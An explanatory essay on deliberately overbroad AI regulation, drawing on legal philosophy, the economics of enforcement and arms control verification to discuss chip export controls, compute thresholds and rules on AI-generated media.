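# Deliberately overbroad AI rules where intent and provenance cannot be verified

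## What a deliberately overbroad rule is

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts in *The governance misspecification problem*. The requirement depended on the chip and the country, so it covered sales to a hospital that wanted to read scans as well as to a laboratory that designed missiles. Both can use the same chip, and an official can seldom be sure from the paperwork which of them is buying it.

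A deliberately overbroad rule forbids or restricts a whole class of things, many of them harmless, because whoever applies it cannot pick out the harmful ones. Governments and campaigners have adopted or proposed such rules for chips, very capable AI models, models that anyone can download, and AI-generated pictures and text. A precise rule would cover only the harmful cases, but enforcing it takes proof of harm, of intent (what a person means to do with a model, chip or piece of content) or of provenance (where a piece of content came from and how someone made it, including whether they used AI). Defenders of broad rules argue that such proof often comes too late or not at all. Critics respond that broad rules burden lawful users because the enforcer lacks information.

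### Rules that cover too much or too little

Legal philosophers usually start with an example from H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles is debatable. Hart used these examples to argue that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases around it.

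Overbreadth is a problem of the core, though, as Hart's opponent Lon Fuller showed. Suppose some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it seems unlikely to hurt anyone. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples, because people could dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. In that example, a railway station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is clearly asleep and has therefore broken the rule, even though it was aimed at other people.

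Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why some such cases always remain. A rule is a generalisation. It picks out a class of cases that only roughly fits the rule's purpose, or "background justification". A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, yet some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds do not. A rule is overinclusive if its wording covers cases that do not cause the harm its makers wanted to prevent, and underinclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Many rules, including the driving age, are both. Which fault a rule has depends on its purpose, as *The governance misspecification problem* illustrates with Hart's ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban's only aim was to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, because many vehicles emit none; if its only aim was to stop loud music, it is underinclusive,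 because people can carry speakers in by hand.

When a rule doesn't fit its purpose in a particular case, officials can treat it as a rule of thumb and set it aside whenever the purpose calls for a different result. Or they can treat it as "entrenched", in Schauer's term, so that the wording is a reason to act even where the result looks wrong. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign that admits a well-behaved guide dog is treating the sign as a rule of thumb.

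A deliberately overbroad rule has to be entrenched, meaning that officials apply it even to people who seem harmless. If officials could excuse those people, they would have to judge harmlessness, which the rule's makers thought they could not do. The rule can still have exceptions if they are easy to check. A "no dogs" sign can exempt guide dogs because a harness is visible from the door, but an exemption for friendly dogs would defeat the rule because someone would have to judge each dog's temperament.

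### What makes the overbreadth deliberate

A rule is deliberately overbroad when its makers know that it covers harmless cases and accept this because they cannot single out the harmful ones. Knowing about the harmless cases without having that reason is common and not very interesting. For example, nearly everyone who votes for a minimum driving age knows that some fifteen-year-olds can drive well.

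Criminal law has had such rules for centuries. Jeremy Bentham called them presumed offences, and they are now called proxy crimes. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) reviews Bentham's examples. In eighteenth-century England, a mother who concealed the birth of an illegitimate child committed a felony, because legislators took concealment as a sign that she had killed the child or meant to. The usual modern example is possession of burglar's tools. Carrying a crowbar in the boot of a car harms nobody, but some legislatures forbid it because burglary is hard to prove. More recently, Britain, Australia and Denmark have made it a crime to travel without a legitimate purpose to areas that terrorist organisations control. The journey itself is harmless, but prosecutors can hardly collect evidence there of what the traveller did.

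Bystranowski and Mungan describe two ways to build such an offence, which they take from the legal scholar Richard McAdams. Both start from a crime with elements A, B and C, where C is hard to prove. A legislature can drop C, as in the offence of accepting an illegal gratuity, which is bribery without the need to prove that the official gave something in return. Or it can write a new offence out of D, E and F, which are innocent in themselves but tend to accompany the crime, as crowbars accompany burglary. AI policy uses both methods. A ban on AI-made videos of election candidates drops an element if it doesn't require proof that a video was meant to deceive. A cap on the computation used to build a model relies on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for a danger that is hard to measure.

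The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks these offences are illegitimate. He argues that if the innocent act makes the real crime practically certain, a prosecutor can already convict for the real crime, so the extra offence is unnecessary. If it doesn't, the offence lets the prosecutor avoid proving the real crime beyond reasonable doubt. This is hard to answer as an argument against convicting people, and courts have sometimes reasoned similarly. In *Benton v. United States* (1956), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction based on a sledgehammer, an axe, a hacksaw and similar tools in the defendant's car, because such tools have many honest uses. The argument is weaker against refusing a chip sale or a permit to train a model, because no court finds anyone guilty in those cases.

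### Broad rules of other kinds

People covered by a deliberately overbroad rule generally know that it covers them, and they complain that it should not. A vague rule is almost the opposite. Schauer lists Montana's former speed rule, which told drivers only that their speed had to be "reasonable" and "prudent", among rules that may have no clear cases at all. Courts do not always distinguish the two kinds of rule. The US Supreme Court struck down a Chicago loitering ordinance as vague, but a writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that its wording was perfectly clear and the problem was only its enormous reach.

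Drafting mistakes also produce overinclusive rules. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, and its definition of an autonomous vehicle was so loose that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators noticed, and the legislature repealed the law and wrote another. Lawmakers who had wanted the breadth would have defended it. Buell (2008), in *The Upside of Overbreadth*, treats overbreadth as avoidable where it comes from careless drafting or from a wrong judgement about how much to criminalise. Deliberate overbreadth is the kind that lawmakers cannot remove without letting harmful conduct through. Buell finds this difficulty worst where people can change their conduct to avoid punishment.

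Some rules are broad because their makers think everything they cover is wrong. A remark of Schauer's about torture shows how these differ from deliberately overbroad rules. If someone bans all torture because they think all of it is wrong, the rule fits its purpose exactly. The same rule is overinclusive if its maker would make an exception for torturing torturers, but bans all torture because people will comply better with a flat prohibition. So the text of an AI ban does not settle whether the ban is deliberately overbroad. One has to look at the reasons its supporters give, which may well differ.

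"Overbreadth" is also a doctrine of US constitutional law, where it has a much narrower meaning. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the test: a court holds a law invalid on its face if it "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech" relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep". The unconstitutional applications must be "realistic, not fanciful" (same decision, quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia). A common example, retold by the free-speech organisation FIRE, is a Los Angeles airport board resolution that banned all "First Amendment activities" in the airport when officials had only wanted to stop solicitation. The doctrine protects speech, whether or not the breadth was intended, so it covered the airport's resolution but ordinarily would not cover a limit on chip exports. Among AI rules, it matters most for bans on AI-made images and text.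 It may also matter for bans on publishing models, because American courts have treated computer code as a form of expression.

### What the rules apply to, and how much they demand

AI rules often define what they cover by a few recurring features. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). It serves as a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its learned parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI.

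Rules differ in how strictly they treat what falls inside such a class. The lightest is a duty trigger, which imposes reporting or safety duties on developers who cross a threshold but forbids nothing. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the government but let them continue. A licence requirement is stricter because nobody may act until an official agrees, and a prohibition, the strictest, forbids the activity altogether.

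Most compute thresholds now in force impose duties on developers rather than banning models. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the authorities, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses thresholds for similar purposes, including disclosure, outside assessment and adverse event reporting, and calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

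A rule's position on this scale determines how much harm an error does. The developer of a harmless model above a duty trigger must do some paperwork and testing, whereas a prohibition would prevent the model from being built. Licences are harder to place. They shift the burden of proof from the official to the applicant, which helps if honest applicants can show something that dishonest ones cannot. If they can't, the official must either approve nearly everyone, which makes the licence a formality, or refuse nearly everyone, which makes it a ban.

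### The argument in five premises

The case for a deliberately overbroad rule comes down to five claims about the class that it covers.

1. Left unregulated, the class does more harm than good.
2. An enforcer cannot tell harmful members of the class from benign ones at the time when the rule must be applied.
3. An enforcer can check whether something belongs to the class, and the rule survives workarounds.
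4. The harm averted exceeds the lawful use lost, chilling included.
5. No narrower rule that can be enforced does as well.

The "cannot" in premise 2 is as much about time as about knowledge. Verifying a fact means establishing it well enough, and soon enough, to act on it under the rule. An investigator may be able to determine a year later what a chip was for, but that is little use to the official who has to decide whether to approve the shipment.

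A workaround, in premise 3, is a way to keep doing what the rule aims to stop while staying outside its wording or reach. Nvidia soon found one for the chip rule. It modified its leading chips to fall outside the 2022 controls and sold the new versions in China until the Commerce Department extended the controls to them in October 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of any further redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day." A rule may therefore survive workarounds because its makers keep amending it, in which case its survival depends on how fast they can do so.

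In premise 4, chilling means that people give up lawful conduct for fear of punishment or a wrongful accusation. This counts as a loss even though the rule never forbade the conduct. For Bystranowski and Mungan, the main trade-off in deciding whether a proxy crime is worth having is between the harm it prevents and the benign behaviour it chills.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which does not follow from premise 1, although people often argue as if it did. Suppose a class does 100 units of harm a year and 60 units of good, so premise 1 is true of it. If the class is banned, nearly all law-abiding users may obey while most harmful users find a workaround. The ban might then remove 54 units of good but only 40 units of harm, which makes things worse. Conversely, banning a class that does more good than harm may be beneficial if the ban stops most of the harm and little of the good.

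Premises 2 and 5 are also easy to confuse. If an enforcer can identify the harmful cases in time and without undue burden, a precise rule is normally enough and premise 5 is false. But premise 5 can also be false when intent stays hidden, because a smaller class of cases may contain nearly all the danger.

### A speed limit and a cabin without knives

The speed limit is the example most people use, but it fits only partly. Lawmakers know it is overinclusive, since some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe, but they have several reasons for accepting that. Bystranowski and Mungan list several advantages that rules of this type have over a plain ban on dangerous driving: prosecutors have simpler facts to prove, the police have less discretion to abuse, and drivers know what they may do, which matters because they are poor judges of their own risk. Only the first advantage concerns the difficulty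 of identifying harmful cases, and that difficulty is partial. Intent hardly matters, a police officer can see that a road is empty or that a car is weaving, and many legal systems keep an offence of dangerous driving alongside the limit.

Bystranowski and Mungan define a proxy crime as conduct that society has no reason to deter for its own sake. Speeding doesn't fit that definition because fast driving is risky as a class. The definition of a deliberately overbroad rule is wider, and a speed limit just meets it, to the extent that neither driver nor officer can reliably judge the danger of a particular drive at the time. A limit that legislators chose purely to give drivers a clear number would not meet it.

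A ban on all knives in an aircraft cabin is a clearer example. Almost every passenger who carries a penknife has a harmless use for it. A screener can find a knife in seconds but cannot tell what its owner intends, and by the time the intention shows, the aircraft is in the air. The ban is also limited to cabins. Knives in general do far more good than harm, but in a cabin they have little ordinary use and could do very great harm. Passengers can put their knives in the hold, so they lose little lawful use.

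Even here, the argument is not conclusive. Someone can improvise a blade from permitted objects, which somewhat weakens premise 3. Premise 5 can also be challenged, since a rule against blades above a certain length is just as easy to enforce and would allow penknives. Whether that rule would work as well depends on what a hijacker can do with a short blade, which we can't learn by screening passengers.

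## Why a ban can be cheaper to enforce than a precise rule

When officials say they "cannot" tell harmful cases from harmless ones, they often mean that finding out would cost more than anyone will pay. An airport screener could probably work out which few penknives were dangerous if given a day to spend on each passenger. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, the economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built a small model around the cost of finding out, to explain why governments so often forbid or ration an activity when most economists would rather tax it.

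They start with laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Suppose a government puts an extra tax on Sunday sales instead. People who badly want a bottle on a Sunday can then pay more for it, which suits them better than a ban. But a shopkeeper can record Sunday's sales as Saturday's or bribe the tax collector, and an inspector has to go through the books to find out. Many inspectors won't bother. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open. A neighbour who could never prove that the accounts were false can also see that the shop is open and complain to the police.

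The usual explanations do not fit all such bans. Lobbying by established firms to keep competitors out does not explain a Sunday ban, which affects every seller alike. Moral disapproval would explain a total ban better than it explains hunting seasons or pollution limits, which allow some of the activity.

### The model step by step

The model is about firms that pollute. Every firm does the same harm, t. A share β of the firms gain a lot from operating (B) and the rest gain little (b). Since t lies between b and B, society is better off if the high-gain firms operate and the low-gain firms close. A ban closes them all. A tax equal to t makes each firm pay for the harm it does, so the low-gain firms choose to close and the others carry on. The tax represents the precise rule because it removes only the activity that does more harm than good.

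The enforcer may be an official who hopes for promotion, a competitor or an angry neighbour. Enforcers gain A from each violation they prove, and they do not care whether the firm was worth keeping. Proving a violation in court costs c under either rule. Finding a violation of the ban is free, because anyone can see that a firm is operating, but discovering that a firm has not paid its tax costs K.

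The values below are only illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Gain to a high-gain firm from operating | 10 |
| b | Gain to a low-gain firm from operating | 1 |
| t | Harm done by each firm that operates | 4 |
| β | Share of firms with the high gain | 0.2 |
| c | Cost of proving a violation | 2 |
| K | Extra cost of finding a violation of the precise rule | 5 |
| A | Enforcer's gain from a proven violation | 1, 4 or 8 |

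Without enforcement, every firm operates, and welfare per firm is βB + (1 − β)b − t = 2 + 0.8 − 4 = −1.2. Under an enforced ban, no firm operates and welfare is 0. Under an enforced tax, only the high-gain firms operate, and welfare is β(B − t) = 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The tax is therefore the best of the three if someone finds it worth enforcing.

Suppose first that A is 1, which is less than c. An enforcer would spend 2 in court to gain 1, so nobody enforces either rule, and welfare is −1.2 under both.

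Now let A be 4, between c and K + c. Under the ban, the enforcer makes a profit of 2 on every firm that opens, and if the fine is large enough, no firm does. Under the tax, the enforcer would have to spend 7 to gain 4, so it doesn't enforce, and firms that expect this operate without paying. The ban gives 0, compared with −1.2 for the tax.

When A is 8, above K + c, the tax becomes worth enforcing, though compliance stays poor. If every firm paid, investigations would find nothing, so enforcers would stop investigating and firms would then stop paying. Behaviour settles where an investigation just breaks even. If x is the share of operating firms that cheat, an investigation costs K and brings in A − c with probability x, so x(A − c) = K and x = K/(A − c). In the example x is 5/6, meaning five in six operating firms don't pay.

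A tax can put the right firms out of business even when firms evade it. Enforcers investigate just often enough that a firm that cheats expects to lose as much in fines as it would have paid in tax. If the tax is 4 and the fine is 16, they investigate one firm in four, so cheating costs a firm 4 on average. A low-gain firm loses money whether it pays or cheats, so it closes.

| Enforcer's gain A | Welfare with a ban | Welfare with the tax | Better rule |
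|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 | Neither |
| 4 | 0 | −1.2 | Ban |
| 8 | 0 | 1.2 | Tax |

These figures leave out enforcement spending, because Glaeser and Shleifer treat it as a transfer. This omission makes the tax look slightly better than it is. With a fine of 16, investigations and court cases would use up about 0.33 of the 1.2, while a ban that everyone obeys costs nothing to run. At A = 8, the tax is still better than the ban when this spending is included.

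### When the ban is worse than no rule

Glaeser and Shleifer assume that an industry in which every firm operates is worse than no industry at all. This is premise 1 of the argument for overbroad rules, and the case for the ban fails without it. In the example, each high-gain firm adds 6 to welfare and each low-gain firm subtracts 3. If β is the share of high-gain firms, welfare without any rule is 6β − 3(1 − β), or 9β − 3, which is negative only when β is below 1/3.

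If β is 0.5, leaving the firms alone gives 1.5 and the ban gives 0. At A = 4, where nobody will enforce the tax, the best policy is therefore to have no rule. Cheap enforcement counts against the ban here, because an unenforced ban would leave the industry running. A ban may work better than a tax because it costs less to enforce, but that doesn't mean a ban is needed.

The severity of the harmful cases matters as much as their frequency. If each low-gain firm took away 60 instead of 3, the ban would beat having no rule until β reached about 0.91. So a class can be nine-tenths harmless and still satisfy premise 1. People who argue about AI bans by counting harmless users often leave out how much damage the harmful ones do, while people who point only to a possible catastrophe leave out how many users are harmless.

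### A tax is easier to enforce than a rule about harmful use

A pollution tax works even if the enforcer doesn't know which firms are valuable, because each firm knows its own gain and decides whether to stay open. Few of the precise rules people propose for AI work this way. A rule that forbids only harmful uses requires the enforcer to tell them apart from harmless ones.

Suppose, as before, that one user in five is harmless and adds 6 to welfare, while the other four are harmful and subtract 3 each. An enforcer pays 5 to find out what a user is doing. With A = 8, the investigation brings in 6 if the user is harmful and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.8. That is less than the investigation costs, so the enforcer who found the tax worth enforcing would not enforce this rule.

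A larger reward would make the enforcer start checking again, but some harmful users would remain, because the enforcer would stop checking if they all left. With these numbers, the precise rule does better than the ban only when A is above 9.5, compared with 7 for the tax.

A precise rule gets harder to enforce as harmless users become more common, because more investigations find nothing. If nine users in ten are harmless, A has to exceed 52 before a random check is worthwhile, though tips and other leads would lower that threshold. A ban does restrict more innocent people when most users are harmless, but a large number of innocent users is not by itself a reason to expect a precise rule to work.

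### Breaches of a ban are not always free to find

Unlike a shop that opens on a Sunday, a forbidden file on a private computer can't be seen from the street. Suppose finding a breach of the ban costs F. Enforcers will then act only if A exceeds F + c, and the ban's advantage over the precise rule is the difference between K and F. In the example, an F of 3 is enough to make the ban unenforceable at A = 4. The ban may still have some advantage for hidden files, because an enforcer who finds one does not also have to establish who made it or why.

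The ban may itself raise F, because it gives people whose conduct was legal a reason to hide it. *What You Don't See Can't Hurt You* (Curry and Mongrain, 2004) models laws against drugs, gambling and prostitution when offenders can spend effort on hiding. In this model, heavier penalties or more policing can even increase the forbidden activity if people respond by hiding it well enough.

Curry and Mongrain think some of this hiding is useful because they assume that much of the harm comes from other people seeing the activity. Their theory would explain why penalties are often low. In Vancouver at the time, noisy carpet cleaning on a Sunday morning carried a fine of up to $2,000, while a first offence of cocaine possession carried up to $1,000 and six months in prison. Their reasoning applies poorly to someone who uses a model to plan an attack. That harm does not depend on witnesses, so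 concealment only makes it harder to prevent.

A ban therefore saves the most on enforcement when bystanders can easily see and report the forbidden activity. Glaeser and Shleifer think their analysis is especially relevant where private individuals do much of the enforcing. Neighbours notice illegal building work and rival fishermen notice a boat fishing out of season, but they couldn't tell whether the offender had paid a tax.

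### People get around bans

In the model, an enforced ban stops everybody. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that real bans are crude and that people work to get around them. When Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that complicated taxes may do even worse where enforcement is poor. This is a fair reason to choose a ban over a tax, but it doesn't show that a ban is better than no rule.

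In the original example, with β = 0.2, premise 4 (that the harm averted exceeds the lawful use lost) fails once half of the low-gain firms evade the ban while the high-gain firms obey it. The evaders then make up 0.4 of all firms and each reduces welfare by 3, so welfare is −1.2, the same as with no rule. If more than half of the low-gain firms evade the ban, welfare is lower than with no rule.

Legislators often respond to evasion by widening the rule. Buell describes a cycle in criminal law in which people change their conduct to escape liability, officials extend the rules to reach them, and the extended rules cover still more harmless conduct. He would rather keep the broad rules and rely more on doctrines about the defendant's state of mind, better-designed enforcement bodies, and changes in sentencing. In *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, he similarly proposes identifying evaders directly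 through an inquiry into good faith. This seems promising where a court has emails and witnesses, but it is much less useful where nobody can establish intent in time.

### Why not simply pay enforcers more?

Raising A, the reward for convictions, from 4 to 8 would make the tax enforceable and lift welfare from 0 under the ban to 1.2. Governments do sometimes raise A, for instance by paying whistle-blowers or letting successful plaintiffs collect triple damages. Glaeser and Shleifer object that a larger reward also attracts bad cases and leads to more false convictions. There are also practical limits to how far A can be raised.

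This objection is strongest for precise rules that depend on intent, because the evidence is easier to distort. An enforcer with a bonus at stake can skew a finding about what a programmer had in mind much more easily than a finding about whether a shop was open.

Glaeser and Shleifer extend the objection to subsidies that lower K or c, but it is less convincing there. Paying for more investigations of the same quality may well produce more bad cases, but a better method that distinguishes guilty people from innocent ones at lower cost would both lower K and reduce mistakes. K depends on the tools and records available, so a ban that is justified this year may stop being justified when they improve.

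### Settling the content of a rule in advance

The model leaves out the cost of writing the two rules, which is where Kaplow (1992) starts in *Rules Versus Standards*. In his terms, lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act. A standard, such as a prohibition on dangerous driving, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether the driving was dangerous. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use, both for people who have to guess what they allow and for judges who have to apply them.

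A regulator pays to draft a rule or standard once but pays to apply it in every decision, so rules save money when the same question arises often. Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 to apply each time, while a standard costs 10 to draft and 3 to apply. The rule is cheaper after 45 decisions. Customs officers who check thousands of similar shipments would pass that number quickly, but a regulator judging a handful of very unusual models might never reach it.

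Rules have a second advantage in Kaplow's analysis. People are more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out in advance how it applies to their plans. Even a sensible standard may have little influence on a developer who cannot predict what a court will call reasonable. This matters most where the harm would be hard to undo, because a court's ruling comes too late to prevent it.

However, a rule about a fast-moving technology may become outdated before it saves as much work as it took to write. The Commerce Department had to broaden its 2022 chip controls after a year. A standard banning the sale of chips "suited to training advanced models" would not have needed that amendment, but exporters would have found it harder to tell which chips it covered.

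None of this is yet an argument for breadth. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is, and overinclusiveness is mainly a matter of detail. In *Legal Origins*, Glaeser and Shleifer contrast a law against trading on non-public information with one that forbids all trading by insiders within a set number of days of a company announcement. The ban on all trading spares the prosecutor from proving what an insider knew, but it also stops an executive with no inside information from selling shares to buy a house. A legislature could settle the law's content in advance and still exempt sales scheduled months earlier.

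Such exemptions make a rule more detailed. In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, Kaplow (1995) shows that more detailed rules allow better control of behaviour but are harder for people to understand and for courts to apply, and that some people will choose not to learn them at all. Anyone defending a broad AI rule has to show that the burden of adding exemptions would have outweighed the benefits, and general arguments for clear rules don't show this.

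### Selective enforcement

Enforcers in the 2001 model pursue every violator whose case is worth bringing. Real police forces and regulators have limited budgets, and a broad rule gives them more violators than they can handle, so they choose which ones to pursue. Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, argues that the wording of criminal statutes has much less to do with who gets punished than people suppose. He thinks broad definitions of crime mostly give power to prosecutors, whom he calls "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers".

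A federal law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct tax administration. In *Marinello v. United States* (2018), the government argued that any breach of the tax rules could count as obstruction. Justice Breyer, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected that reading, noting that it could apply to someone who pays a babysitter $41 a week in cash without withholding tax. Prosecutors would have decided which of these employers to charge, and very few would ever have been charged.

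Brennan-Marquez's *Extremely Broad Laws* compares such laws with general warrants, which once let agents of the British Crown search whole townships. The holder of a general warrant did not have to explain why they had picked one house and not another, and a very broad law gives a police officer much the same freedom. Under Chicago's loitering ordinance, the police could order a group to disperse if they believed it included a gang member and could see no purpose in its being there. Justice Stevens imagined a gang member and his father standing outside a baseball stadium, perhaps to rob a fan or perhaps to catch sight of a famous player. Knowing that the police might move people on did not help them. Moran's *Overbroad Protest Laws* (2025) lists unjust arrests, police intrusion and police violence among the effects of broadly worded protest laws.

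One reply comes from Glaeser and Shleifer's *Legal Origins*, which draws on the history of European courts. A king who employs many judges cannot know the details of every case. If the law draws a bright line, he can still check whether the accused crossed it and whether the judge convicted, and he can reward or dismiss judges accordingly. Under a vaguer law, he cannot tell a corrupt acquittal from a thoughtful one. Napoleon inherited judges who did not share his views, and Glaeser and Shleifer read his legal code as an attempt to control them. They find the same method in the US Forest Service, whose rangers worked alone in remote places under pressure from logging companies. The service gave rangers very detailed manuals so that their superiors could check whether they had followed the instructions.

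The reply is partly right. An official who has to refuse every chip sale to a listed country has less room to do favours or take bribes than one who judges each buyer's intentions. But this check works only on cases that someone has brought. If a police officer ignores nine speeding drivers and stops the tenth, the tenth driver's ticket is correct, and a superior who reviews it won't notice the bias without knowing about the other nine.

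Whether a superior can check an enforcer's decisions depends on how the rule works. Under a licensing system every applicant leaves a record, so an auditor can compare approvals with refusals. A ban on something that millions of people do at home leaves no record of the people the enforcer did not pursue, so Stuntz's objection is strongest there. Even a recorded case can mislead if the person who establishes the facts dislikes the rule. When English law prescribed hanging for thefts above one shilling, juries that wanted to spare a thief undervalued the stolen goods.

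Bright lines also help only to the extent that the person at the top is trustworthy. Glaeser and Shleifer themselves find that central control of judges works badly under dictators, who use it for their own ends. A government that wants to harass its critics could easily find some who had broken a broad AI rule, and the officials who enforced it against them would be following instructions.

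## Why intent and provenance are hard to verify

In the enforcement model, finding out whether someone had broken a precise rule took resources, but an enforcer who spent them always got a correct answer in time. Real enforcers often can't rely on this. The answer may take too many resources to get, it may come too late, or the evidence may not contain it.

Suppose a chatbot user pastes in a program and asks for a list of its security flaws. The program's owner would ask this to fix the flaws, and an intruder would ask it to exploit them. If they type the same words, nobody can tell from the message which of them sent it.

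Inspectors with full access to a data centre's logs and staff could probably establish what the chips were doing. The obstacle is more often that this access would expose the owner's trade secrets, and perhaps government work, to people who might misuse them.

Verification can come too late, even when it takes little effort. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies lessons from arms control to AI and notes that detecting a forbidden training run is informative but gives no warning if the developer has already finished and copied the model. Doctored photographs pose the same problem on a smaller scale. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small edit may come to light only days after publication, when a reporter finds the original or the creator explains what they changed.

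More funding helps when verification is expensive, and a waiting period before approval may help when it is slow. Neither helps when the evidence is missing, so the enforcer has to obtain new evidence, for instance by checking users' identities, or use a rule that doesn't depend on the missing fact.

### The same order can serve two purposes

A dishonest chip buyer can state the same purpose as an honest one. Even a truthful statement is weak evidence of how the chips will be used, because the owner can repurpose them the next day. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that computing power meant for climate modelling can equally run simulations for military planning. Models can be repurposed just as easily. An army could adapt a model built for medical diagnosis to battlefield triage, or one built for customer support to intelligence analysis. According to Hickey, this flexibility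 distinguishes foundation models, the large general models on which developers build many products, from earlier, narrower systems.

An enforcer has even less evidence when someone downloads an open-weight model. A security team testing its company's defences and a gang trying to breach them download the same file, and the developer doesn't see what either does with it afterwards. Some people download a model before they have decided how to use it. If a student downloads one out of curiosity and turns to fraud a year later, a check on the day of the download could not have detected that intent because the student had not yet formed it.

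Context sometimes reveals intent. A user who asks how to get into a named hospital's records has shown a good deal about their purpose, and a company's owners or earlier orders may also be revealing. But people with something to hide have good reason to omit such details, so these checks work best against careless people.

### Missile silos and fermenters

Arms control negotiators have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI regulators have. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.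 It matters because inspectors may learn more than they came to check. A visit to a drone factory to verify a limit on armed drones could show a rival how the country makes all its drones.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
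| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

Military missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets during the 1960s. Early in the decade, the superpowers launched both from similar-looking pads above ground. When they discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the late 1960s, military missiles were going into hardened silos while space rockets stayed on their pads. In the 1970s negotiations, the Americans stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets and their sites, and much less to better satellites.

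Daley explains that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, which Daley attributes partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrecy and export controls.

But inspectors can sometimes check how a technology is used even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet states accepted inspectors under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states did so because nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy, and an inspection therefore reveals little about anything else.

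The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how banning a whole class of weapons can make verification easier. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether the warheads were nuclear or conventional. The ban was overinclusive if the aim was only to remove nuclear weapons, but it meant that an inspector who found such a missile had found a violation and did not have to establish what it carried. Under a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone, inspectors would have had to check the warheads at every base, and their findings could have become outdated whenever someone swapped a warhead.

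The treaty had advantages that an AI ban would lack. Only the armed forces used the missiles, so the parties gave up no civilian benefits. They also agreed to highly intrusive inspections for a set period, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. Hickey uses the treaty as a case study and proposes, among other things, limits on specific weapon platforms, which resemble missiles much more than general-purpose models do.

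### Where general-purpose models fit

General-purpose AI models are more like fermenters, which have both civilian and military uses, than missile silos, which have an obvious military purpose. Vaynman and Volpe expect treaties to control military AI to fail because any sign of a system's purpose would be deep in its code, which states would not let rivals inspect. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that others could then respond only after the damage was done.

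Hickey agrees that these models are highly integrated and generally hard to distinguish, but argues that the difficulty varies by stage of development. Among the inputs to a model, Hickey considers computing power a more promising place to look for differences than data or algorithms. Daley places large training clusters between silos and fermenters. The clusters are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity and cooling, but the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies. A monitor is therefore more likely to learn that a large cluster exists than what it is for, which favours rules about size over rules about purpose.

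Vaynman and Volpe's evidence applies only indirectly to most AI rules. They excluded components such as microprocessors from their cases, so they did not test their theory on chips. Their theory also concerns states, which can refuse inspections, whereas a government can compel domestic companies to disclose their records. Integration still matters domestically, but in a different way, because a government that reads everyone's chatbot conversations to find a few dangerous ones also reads about other people's illnesses, lawsuits and business plans.

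### What detectors, watermarks and credentials can prove

Whether AI made a picture is a fact about the past, so there is at least an answer to find when an enforcer investigates, unlike with a future intention. Making a rule broader does not always remove the need to prove provenance. Under a ban on all AI-made videos of election candidates, for example, a prosecutor still has to prove that AI made the video.

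AI detectors look for statistical traces of AI in a finished text or image. Some text detectors learn from large collections of human writing paired with AI versions, while others measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Many image detectors look for fine patterns in the pixels. All of them estimate the likelihood of AI use from resemblance, so their results are not a record of how someone made the item.

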